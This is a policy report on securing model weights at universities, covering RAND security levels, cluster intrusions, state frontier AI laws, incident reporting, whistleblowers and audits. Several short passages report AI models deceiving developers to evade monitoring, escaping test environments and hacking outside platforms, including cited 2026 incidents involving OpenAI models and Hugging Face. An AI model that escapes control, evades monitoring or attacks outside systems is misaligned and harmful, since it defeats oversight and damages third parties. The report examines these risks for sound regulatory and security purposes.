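Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so even someone who controls the host machine cannot read it. Limiting a server's outgoing data is simpler. If hardware capped output at one megabit per second, copying Apertus would take 13 days instead of two minutes, which would give the security team time to notice. A model with a trillion parameters would take about six months to copy, so the same cap protects a small academic model less well.

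RAND offers the security levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen.

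In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of how an AI company could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The maximum budget is more than the estimated $750 million cost of an entire academic programme to train a frontier model.

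Under the draft, the developer works on a network with no outside connections and keeps the weights in more isolated enclaves within it. Each enclave must fit in a single building and can run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting of staff may not be enough without government help. They also find security gaps in current chips. For example, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's processor.

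*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a second addition to the framework, defining five similar levels for protecting the techniques that make models better. It mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person to the parts they need to know. The upper levels also restrict travel, remote work and communication. A university that publishes its methods has little to protect in this way, and a department that tried to protect them would have to stop holding open seminars on its own work. Neither of these 2026 documents replaces RAND's levels for weights.

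None of the laws specifies a security level. SL2 seems a sensible aim for a model that the lab will soon publish, because a criminal group has little reason to spend heavily on a file that will be free in a few weeks. A lab that withholds a hazardous model should aim for SL3, since SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. If a foreign state would try hard to steal the model, the lab would need at least SL4.

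### Breaches of university office systems

Most evidence on university security concerns email, payroll, and student and donor records, not the computers used to train models. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes some of the best regular figures. For its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 49 higher education institutions between August and December 2025 and asked whether each had identified a cyber security breach or attack in the previous 12 months. All but one (98%) had, compared with 43% of businesses.

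Most businesses are much smaller than a university, so large businesses are a fairer comparison. Their figure in DSIT's main survey is 69%, which narrows the gap by almost half.

The type of attack matters more than how many institutions report one, since a single phishing email is enough for an institution to answer yes. DSIT's figures on attack types combine universities with further education colleges and cover only institutions that had identified an attack.

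| Reported in the past 12 months | Universities and colleges | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 96% | 88% |
| Viruses, spyware or other malware, excluding ransomware | 51% | 16% |
| Unauthorised access by staff | 29% | 2% |
| Unauthorised access by outsiders | 17% | 2% |
| Harm to systems or data | 49% | 19% |

Another 23% of the universities and colleges reported unauthorised access by students. Insiders therefore seem to be a much more common problem in education than in business. Protection against insiders is what separates SL3 from SL2.

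Universities may also report more attacks because they look harder. Almost all surveyed universities used security monitoring tools, and 45% had acted on all ten of the government's recommended security steps, compared with 30% of large businesses. A survey of this kind cannot distinguish more attacks from better detection. It also misses undetected intrusions, which is a serious gap for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of up to 11.9 percentage points, although it is much narrower for a figure as high as 98%.

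In the interviews that followed the survey, one university's security specialist said that the team had shrunk from five people to one, and that it should be installing more software updates but "there's nobody there to do it".

Large breaches in the United States also mostly involve personal records. Columbia University told about 870,000 people in 2025 that an intruder might have taken their data. Later that year, intruders tricked their way into the fundraising and alumni systems of the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard University. None of these universities reported a theft of model weights.

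A breach of a university's office systems can put its computing cluster at risk if the same password works on both. An attacker who steals a password with a fake payroll email, for example, could use it to get into the machine that holds the model weights.

### The 2020 attacks on academic supercomputers

The best public evidence on the security of research clusters is from May 2020, when intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several countries. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists affected centres in Munich, Dresden and Freiburg, and the Swiss national centre that later trained Apertus on a newer machine. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the operators of ARCHER in Edinburgh, then the UK's national supercomputer, took it offline and had to replace every password and login key.

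The intruders moved between sites with stolen credentials for Secure Shell (SSH), the usual way to log in to a remote research computer. SecurityWeek reports that they used some machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and others to disguise their connections. Its account comes from the security team at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, which described two incidents that may or may not have been connected. EGI had no evidence at the time that its own centres were affected (EGI, 2020).

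*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a more detailed account from the University of Bath, where James Davenport led the response. The university's cluster had about 400 users, half of them students, and no incident plan of its own. A warning arrived late on a Monday evening with an uninformative subject line. On Tuesday evening the administrator saw no sign that intruders had full control of the machine. By Wednesday afternoon the team believed that the intruders did have full control, and it shut the cluster down for nine days.

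An alert circulated among the centres described a hidden program that gave intruders full control and another that probably altered the log files. Bath found signs that intruders had gained access and done preparatory work, but a week after the first warning it still had no evidence of whether they had taken anything. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. Six years later, researchers without access to classified information still don't know how the intruders gained full control.

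Bath's policy was to keep sensitive data off the cluster, so the uncertainty did limited damage there. A lab with an unreleased model on the machine could not have told its funder or a regulator whether the weights had been stolen. A nine-day shutdown of the 4,096 chips that the first Apertus used at its peak would also cost about $1.8 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

### Why clusters are hard to secure

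A research cluster exists to let many people from many places share one machine, and most of its security problems follow from that. Heavy users of Bath's cluster also had accounts at regional and national centres. To avoid typing passwords, they logged in with SSH keys, which have a public half stored on the cluster and a private half stored on the user's own computer. The user can protect the private half with a passphrase, but the software allows it to be left blank, and the cluster's administrator can't tell whether the user set one.

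SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has logged in to, and often a file of instructions for reaching them. An intruder who breaks into one account may therefore find the key, the addresses and the route to the next cluster in the same folder. Davenport concludes that these arrangements suited a time when all attackers were outside the system, and that the arrangements are no longer suitable.

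Updating the software is slow. Jobs on the Bath cluster could run for a week, so before installing anything, the staff had to stop accepting new jobs and wait for the running ones to finish. They did this about once a year. The company that had assembled the system had gone out of business, and when the team tried to rebuild it on a newer version of the operating system, they had problems with the storage software. They returned to the old version, with updates. Faster patching would probably not have stopped the attack, because the intruders seem to have used a flaw that nobody had yet reported.

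Shared storage is another weakness. Clusters usually keep all projects' files on one system so that every processor can reach them, and only permission settings separate one project from another. An intruder with full control of the system can ignore those settings. Encrypting the disks gives only limited protection, because a training job needs the decrypted weights in memory.

Students and visitors leave regularly, and their unused accounts accumulate unless staff close them. If each of the 200 students on Bath's cluster used it for four years, staff would have to close about 50 student accounts a year. DSIT reports that one British university deleted about 150,000 alumni accounts that nobody had used for years, after attackers had exploited some of them.

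Many universities also run research traffic on a fast network outside the main campus firewall, because inspecting every packet would slow large data transfers. Such a network can still be secure if it admits only known machines and services. But a thief could also use it to copy model weights quickly, and a 140-gigabyte transfer would not stand out among the files that physicists and geneticists send every day.

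Companies have some of these problems too. Staff at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker covers only closed models and calls open weights "a whole other situation".

Academic labs have the advantage of small teams. A lab the size of Marin could easily meet even the strictest expert advice on how many people should have access to the weights. The hundreds of other people with accounts on the same machine are a harder problem, because most of them work on something else and have no reason to accept tighter rules.

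### Enclaves for sensitive research

Universities already handle sensitive data from medical records, export-controlled engineering and defence research. They usually store and process this data in an enclave, a separate group of computers with its own accounts, storage and network rules. Purdue University runs a cluster called Weber for export-controlled research, and the University of Florida has a restricted section of its HiPerGator supercomputer.

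In the United States, many enclaves follow SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on computers outside government. The version that defence contracts use has 110 requirements, on matters such as who can log in, what the system records, how staff install updates and how they respond to an intrusion. A lab's own model weights would not normally count as government information, so the lab could adopt the standard voluntarily.

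NIST also publishes guidance for supercomputers. SP 800-223 divides a system into zones for login, management, computing and storage. Operators can then put the strictest checks on the login and management machines, where checks do little harm to performance, and use lighter ones between the processors. A companion document, SP 800-234, adapts 60 standard security controls to supercomputers. NIST first issued it as a draft in 2025.

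Two legal settlements suggest that a university can have an enclave policy without having a secure enclave. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 defence and space contracts. The US Department of Justice alleged that the university had not put required controls in place and had misstated when it would do so. In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000. The government alleged that a Georgia Tech lab doing sensitive cyber-defence research had no antivirus software until December 2021, and that the university had reported a security score for a nonexistent campus-wide system.

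Both cases ended without a finding of liability, and neither settlement was based on a theft, so they are evidence about compliance, not about how often intruders succeed. The problems came to light because former technology or security staff of the universities brought the cases. A regulator that relied on a university's own description of its security might not have found them.

The Department of Defense has since begun to replace self-assessment with outside certification for many contracts. It estimated that an assessment against SP 800-171 would cost a larger organisation about $118,000 over three years, not counting the cost of the controls.

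Even a well-run enclave of this type would not reach SL3. SP 800-171 is one item on RAND's list for that level. The list also includes a programme to detect insider threats, well-funded attack exercises by an elite outside team, and software that lets researchers use the weights but not copy them. That last measure conflicts with much academic work. A chemist can usually do research through such software, but people who study how a model computes its answers need to read and change the weights directly.

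Enclaves are also limited in size, because universities typically build them for individual projects, not for training runs on thousands of chips. A lab could instead train on part of a large cluster and temporarily give that part its own login machines, storage and network. The cluster's operator would have to agree, and other users would lose access to those chips even when the lab was not using them. If 1,024 reserved H100s stood idle for a tenth of the year, the lost time would be worth about $1.8 million, far more than the certification would cost.

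### Research security rules

American universities must also follow federal research security rules, but these mostly concern people and money. A January 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, directed agencies to collect fuller information about researchers' foreign ties and to require security programmes at large research institutions. Under White House guidelines from July 2024, an institution with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding needs a programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls.

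A university with such a programme has staff who know how to vet visitors and review partnerships, which helps against insider threats, but it may not have anyone monitoring the files on a cluster. Nonprofit developers with little federal funding may lack both kinds of staff.

Congress has considered adding to these rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a short subtitle on research security, but neither of its two sections mentions model weights. One section would apply existing law to all activities under the act. That law requires researchers to disclose their funding when they apply for federal grants and restricts participation in certain foreign talent programmes. The other section would require fellows and contractors who work temporarily at federal agencies to certify that they will not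 perform inherently governmental functions.

Other parts of the draft would do more for weight security:

- The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers, would have to set minimum security requirements for everyone who uses it. It could add stricter tiers for riskier work.
- The same service would have to comply with NSPM-33 and name a senior person responsible for research security. It could not accept anyone employed by certain foreign governments.
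- The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would publish voluntary security tools and guidelines for people who run the systems that train AI models.
- The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress within a year on how developers protect the weights of highly capable models, and whether that protection is good enough.

The tiers are the most promising idea for academic developers. A student fine-tuning a small public model could keep ordinary access, while a team with a hazardous unreleased model would work under stricter controls. The ban on foreign government employees would be harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a professor at a foreign state university counts as one. The ban does not exclude foreign students in general.

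The draft would also make any theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, even if nobody was hurt.

### Measures and costs

The table rates the main measures for a team of 20 people on a six-month training project. The cost estimates use the risk assessment's rates for staff and outside specialists, plus $50 for each hardware security key. The figure for outside certification comes from the Defense Department.

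Together, the five measures a lab could take now would cost about $25,000, less than 1% of the estimated cost of training Olmo 3. They cover some of the most important parts of SL1 and SL2, but the university would also have to maintain basic security, such as prompt software updates and a team that can respond to an intrusion. A dedicated enclave makes sense for a lab that expects to withhold a model, and several universities could share one.

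An ordinary campus could not implement the measures in the last group. A few universities run separate defence laboratories with classified facilities and vetted staff, and could implement some of these measures there, but most foreign students and visiting researchers would then be unable to take part.

| Measure | RAND level | Rating | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hardware security keys for each person with access | SL2 | Feasible now | $2,000 |
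| Encrypted weights on servers only, never on laptops | SL2 | Feasible now | $7,500 for two weeks' work |
| Monthly review of accounts and access logs | SL2 | Feasible now | $4,500 for six days' work |
| Fingerprints of checkpoints and released files | Outside the levels | Feasible now | $750 for a day's work |
| Ten-day security test by outsiders | SL2 | Feasible now | $10,000 |
| Separate login machines, storage and network | SL3 | Dedicated enclave | $90,000 for one engineer, plus equipment and idle chips |
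| SP 800-171 with outside certification | SL3 | Dedicated enclave | $118,000 over three years, plus the controls |
| Approval by two people for any copy of the weights | SL3 | Dedicated enclave | Mostly staff time and delay |
| Insider-threat programme and elite attack exercises | SL3 | Dedicated enclave, probably shared | No reliable estimate |
| Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Beyond a university | No reliable estimate |
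| Isolated buildings, vetted staff and eight layers of security | SL5 | Beyond a university | No reliable estimate |

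## Transparency reports, incident notices and audits

A university that publishes a frontier model must describe it in a transparency report, and if someone steals the model's weights, the university may have to notify the authorities. This paperwork costs much less than securing a cluster. But someone must decide within days, on behalf of the whole institution, whether a law applies, and the professors who run training projects rarely have that authority.

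### What a transparency report contains

All three state laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items, and large frontier developers must add four summaries. The lists in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois act match each other and follow California's.

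The table compares them with what the Apertus team published with its model in September 2025. No state law covered Apertus, which was far below the threshold, but it is a fair example of a well-documented academic release.

| Item | Who must include it | Apertus at release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | Yes, by email |
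| Release date | Every frontier developer | Year and month, in the model's name |
| Languages supported | Every frontier developer | A total of more than 1,000, not a full list |
| Types of output | Every frontier developer | Yes, text |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | In general terms |
| Restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Yes, in the licence and terms of use |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large developers | No |
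| Results of those assessments | Large developers | No |
| Role of outside evaluators | Large developers | No |
| Other steps taken under the frontier AI framework | Large developers | No |

A developer may put this information in a larger document, such as a model card, the description that normally accompanies a model's files. The Apertus team could have met the basic requirement by adding a few lines to its card. This would have taken at most a day, or $750 at the staff rates used earlier. The laws mention the developer's own website, but most academic model cards are on Hugging Face, so a cautious lab would also put a copy on the university's site.

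The four summaries are easy to write only if the lab has done a risk assessment. A university that had spent $120,000 on one could probably summarise it in a week, for about $3,750. Illinois also requires a machine-readable format. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no standard for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A short, candid account of limited testing might therefore comply.

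Developers of every size must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although New York and Illinois excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A press release that called a barely tested model "safe" could break this rule. Developers of any size may redact their reports to protect security or trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years. Many grants and most doctorates end sooner, so the university should store the records centrally.

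The FRONTIER Act bill lists the risk items for every frontier developer, but it ties them to assessments under a frontier AI framework, which only large developers must have. It also gives the release of model weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a university that first offered its model through a website and later published the weights might have to write a second report.

### Which incidents count

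The state laws recognise four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

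The second type requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from one of three causes: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

Crowell & Moring's summary of the Illinois act lists unauthorised access to weights but omits the injury condition in the Illinois General Assembly text. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no injury condition for either unauthorised access to weights or loss of control.

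Academic labs are probably most likely to encounter the fourth type, because some of them study deception. The laws exclude deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. If a student noticed the model being deceptive during ordinary coding, the lab would have to consider whether the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if it had harmed nobody.

| Law | Would stolen weights alone count? | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
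|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York | No | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
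| FRONTIER Act bill | Yes | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

All four also give the developer only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The ordinary incident report is short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief plain description, and the developer may amend it later.

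A lab below the compute threshold has no duty to report but may choose to. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from the public as well as frontier developers.

### A stolen student account

Suppose that in 2027 a private university in Illinois, with $3 billion in annual revenue, is training a model with 400 billion parameters on a cluster that many departments share. Training on 50 trillion tokens will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A checkpoint takes up 800 gigabytes.

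- **Saturday, 2 a.m.** Someone logs in with a doctoral student's stolen key and copies the latest checkpoint. At 10 gigabits per second, this takes about 11 minutes.
- **Monday, 9 a.m.** The cluster's administrator notices a login from an unfamiliar country and locks the account.
- **Tuesday, 4 p.m.** The student confirms that somebody else logged in. Network logs show that 800 gigabytes left one project folder.
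- **Wednesday, 11 a.m.** An engineer from the lab tells the university's security office that the folder held unreleased weights.

No state law requires a report yet, because the theft has not injured anyone, but the federal bill would require one. Its 72-hour period most naturally starts at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, when one office first has all the facts, so the report would be due at 11 a.m. on Saturday. But a regulator could argue that the period starts at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, because by then the administrator knew that an outsider had copied the folder and the lab knew what was in it, so the university's staff together had all the facts. The report would then be due at 4 p.m. on Friday.

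The bill's reporting rules do not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The university would be wise to file by Friday and amend the report if necessary, since a late report could cost up to $1 million a day. If an outside computing centre ran the cluster, its administrator's knowledge would be less likely to count as the university's. The lab might then have more time, but it might hear about the theft weeks late unless its contract with the centre required prompt notice.

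The university is the legal body with the duty to report, so someone who can act for it, such as the vice president for research, should decide whether to report, with advice from the university's lawyers. That person needs the security office to say whether the access was unauthorised, and the lab to say what the files were and how dangerous the model could be. A half-day rehearsal for four people would cost about $1,500 in staff time and would show whether they can reach one another at a weekend.

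Real intrusions are often less clear. A week after the first warning in 2020, the University of Bath still could not tell whether intruders had taken anything from its cluster. The bill's definition covers unauthorised access as well as copying, so a lab in Bath's position should probably report once it has good reason to think intruders reached the weights.

The state laws could still apply later. If the thief used the model to injure someone, the theft would become a critical safety incident, and the 72-hour reporting period in Illinois would start when the university learned enough to connect the injury with the stolen weights. The university might not learn this until months later, perhaps from the police.

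The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death, but under the state definitions a theft counts as one only after it has hurt someone. Read literally, these laws would not require a university to warn anyone even if it knew a thief was about to use its model in an attack, though it obviously should.

From 2028, the university would also have to follow its own frontier AI framework, because Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking it. If the framework promised to report every theft of weights to the state, the university would have to report this theft even if it injured no one.

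### Students, visitors and whistleblowers

California and Illinois, unlike New York, protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection in California.

The definition suits a company with a safety department but leaves out many people in a university lab:

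- A doctoral student with a paid research post who red-teams the model is probably covered, if the state treats student researchers as employees.
- A student on a fellowship who does the same work may not be covered, because a fellowship is often not employment.
- A master's student who tests the model for course credit is almost certainly not covered.
- A visiting researcher is usually someone else's employee. The Illinois definition does not specify whose employee the person must be, so a visitor could claim protection, but the more natural reading is the developer's own staff.
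- An administrator who runs the whole cluster is covered only if managing the risk of these incidents is part of the job.

In the example, the student whose account was stolen might be the first to suspect that the lab was hiding the theft. Neither state's frontier law would protect a complaint from that student unless the student also worked on safety. The Illinois act leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place for other employees, but that does not help people who are not employees.

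Retaliation also takes different forms in a university, where a supervisor can withhold a reference, delay a thesis or end a visiting researcher's stay without dismissing anyone. A university could solve most of this itself by extending the same protection to everyone with access to the model, whatever their status.

Illinois requires every frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them each year. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who complained every month, and report to its officers and directors every quarter. A university's existing ethics hotline could serve as the channel if the people who answer it can recognise a report about model safety.

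### Who signs

The state laws do not specify who must sign a transparency report or an incident notice. At most universities a professor can publish a paper without permission but cannot sign a contract for the institution, and a legal filing is closer to a contract. If every report has to pass through the office that approves grants, the university may miss a 72-hour deadline. It should therefore authorise a named official and a deputy in advance.

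Illinois and New York require large developers to do some of this. The developers' disclosure statements must name three contacts, the first of whom answers the regulator's questions. Privately held companies also list owners with a stake of 5% or more, but a university or charity without owners can presumably leave that part blank.

By default, large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, which is frequent for a lab that runs one model for a few experiments. In California and Illinois, the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

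### Public records at state universities

The three states protect incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot use such requests to obtain the contents of reports to Cal OES, though the governor and legislators can receive them, possibly with redactions. But a state university would keep its own copy of a report, and the university is itself subject to public-records law.

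SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" from public disclosure. This could protect every copy of the report or only the Office's copy. The first reading makes more sense, since a journalist could otherwise get the same document by asking the university.

The Illinois act supports a similar reading of its exemption. It protects "any report" of an incident submitted to the state, but protects unredacted audit reports only when they are "in the possession of" the emergency agency or the attorney general. The legislature could have limited the exemption for incident reports to the state's copy, as it did for audit reports. The limit on audit reports also suggests that the exemption would not protect an unredacted audit report in a state university's files.

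Even on the broad reading, the exemptions do not clearly cover emails, server logs or an internal account of the theft. Other exemptions, such as those for security information or legal advice, may protect some of these records. State universities in New York and Illinois are probably not covered by the frontier laws, but they could hold such records as partners of a private developer. A federal exemption would not protect these records, because the federal Freedom of Information Act does not govern a state university's files.

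### California's first year of reporting

The public does not yet know how many incident reports California has received. Cal OES's first annual report on them is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The present rules may not collect enough information on serious incidents. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough, and it treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system.

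Events in 2026 support that concern. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. The most likely reason is the injury condition. An academic lab whose model escaped and broke into another university's cluster would probably not have to report the incident either.

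*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegation fits that criticism because it came from an outside group. Outsiders can more easily check academic developers that publish their data, code and weights, but they can't tell from a download whether a lab concealed a theft.

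California may soon expand its requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on November 18, 2026, cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent verification during training, development and deployment. The announcement does not specify whether the "companies" in these proposals would include universities. If the legislature removed the injury condition, the stolen-account case would become reportable in California.

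The annual reports will combine and anonymise incidents, but a university may still be identifiable if it is the only academic frontier developer in the state. The reports will also come too late to help other computing centres. An attacker with a student's stolen key can get into accounts at several centres within hours, so the university should warn those centres directly, regardless of what it reports to the state.

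### Annual audits

Illinois requires a yearly audit starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, and examines its internal controls. The audit does not directly test whether the model is safe, so a university with a modest framework could pass by following it carefully.

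The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require confidentiality or a review on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. For an open-weight model, the five years might start when the university removes the download, or might never start, because other people will still have copies.

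Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. A rich university could have trouble meeting this requirement, because its endowment may own part of an evaluation company through a venture fund, and its professors may have founded one.

Neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill gives a cost for the audit. As an illustration, three auditors working for 20 days each at $1,000 a day would cost $60,000. Large auditing firms may charge more, and at $3,000 a day the fee would be $180,000. Adding a month of a staff member's time for preparation brings the annual cost to between $75,000 and $195,000. A university with over $500 million in revenue can afford that, but the expense may continue after the research grant ends. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model, and it is unclear whether a university that trained one model and then stopped still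 counts. If it does, ten years of audits would cost $750,000 to $1.95 million.

The supply of auditors is uncertain. The Illinois act helps by accepting firms that have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. But a university looking for an auditor in early 2028 will find few official signs of quality. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that a new California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 1, 2027. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, but it doesn't start until 2029. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed the signing of both laws, and the governor has told agencies to speed up their work on them. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers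 consider a trial audit before the legally required one, which would also show a university early whether it can find a suitable auditor.

The FRONTIER Act bill would require a similar annual audit of large developers, limited to whether they comply with their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. That duty would begin only a year after the government licensed the first organisation with room for a client. The drafters evidently expected a shortage, as the bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there were enough licensed organisations.

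A verifier could subcontract part of its work to a specialist organisation, such as a university lab. The subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and a lab with industry funding might not meet them.

Few universities would spend enough on AI to need an audit under the bill. If Congress passed the bill, its preemption clause would probably end the Illinois audit requirement, and the $3 billion university in the example would no longer need an audit.

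## Attaching safety conditions to shared computing

The duties described so far apply to a university only if a law covers it. A public computing centre can impose conditions more simply, by attaching them to the free time on large machines that labs apply for. Those conditions would bind any recipient that accepted them, including a state university that is probably not a "person" under the frontier laws, a New York college doing exempt research, and a biology lab whose model is far below every compute threshold.

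### From application to final report

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives researchers time on computers owned by universities, government laboratories and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that its pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service, with a $35 million operations centre run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

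*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in the first two columns below. The third column gives a safety condition that would fit each step.

| Step | What happens now | Possible safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The team sends up to three pages, CVs and a list of members | State the planned compute, any starting model, hazardous data and release plans |
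| Review | At least two reviewers judge the proposal, in roughly monthly rounds | A separate safety reader clears it or refers it to specialists |
| Allocation | A committee with someone from every provider picks a machine, and the team hears within three months | The award lists required tests and security measures |
| Use | The team has 12 months and sends progress reports | The team shows test results before using its last block of hours |
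| Final report | The team reports what it did | The team reports total compute and test results before any release |

A safety question would fit easily into the proposal, where applicants already have to declare export-controlled code, health records and proprietary data. Most could answer a question about dangerous biology or hacking with one word.

The review process is less well prepared for safety conditions. Reviewers consider whether a project matches the programme's focus areas, is ready to start, is feasible, needs the resources, has a capable team and has properly estimated its computing requirements. None of these criteria concerns the harm a finished model could do. A proposal to study safety may do well, because one focus area is research that makes AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, but reviewers do not favour a project for being safe itself.

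A safety condition has to apply to the release of the weights, not only to the final report, since a team can publish its weights months before it writes the report.

A safety condition that required teams to withhold dangerous models would conflict with NAIRR's rule that research products "must be made openly available". NAIRR could let teams withhold hazardous weights if a reviewer from outside the team agreed. Without that reviewer, a team could cite safety to keep a result that was valuable but not dangerous to itself.

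Operators probably already have the power to enforce such conditions. Researchers get time on some NAIRR machines through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* binds users to the "conditions of use as defined by your approved ACCESS project" and entitles operators to "regulate, suspend or terminate your access". If an approved project included a safety test, skipping it would breach the policy.

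The penalty is weak once training is over, however, because the team can then copy the model's weights to another machine, and the centre can do little except refuse the team's next request. A lab with no cluster of its own would take the threat of refusal seriously, but one with other options might not.

### What an operator can see

A centre's scheduling software records which account ran each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Staff can also see how much data a project stores and sends out. They cannot tell from these records what a model is for or what data it was trained on. Administrators could open the files, but few researchers would accept routine inspection, and most administrators could learn very little from a folder of weights.

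The hours do set an upper limit on training compute:

maximum operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision, so even a perfectly efficient run would need 2.8 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 operations and 28 million to reach 10^26. At 8-bit precision, which some developers use, the chips are up to twice as fast, and these minimums fall to as little as 1.4 million and 14 million. An operator can therefore be sure that a project allocated a million H100-hours will not perform 10^25 operations on its machine, whatever the team says about the model.

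The operator cannot see compute from before the project, which is why the proposal should name any starting model.

Operators also can't tell from the number of computing hours whether a project's subject is hazardous. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas machine for the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Nothing suggests that Baker's project is dangerous, but a hazardous protein-design project could be just as small. Operators should therefore ask about subject matter as well as compute.

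### Which programmes could support a threshold-scale run

At realistic speeds, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours and 10^26 take about 69 million. The table shows each figure as a share of the chip-hours each programme's main machines could supply in a year if they did nothing else.

| Programme | Main AI chips | 10^25 run | 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres | 58% | 580% |
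| Empire AI, New York | About 400, mostly newer Blackwell chips | About 100% | About 1,000% |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | Not possible | Not possible |
| AI Research Resource, UK | 5,448 on Isambard-AI in Bristol | 15% | 150% |
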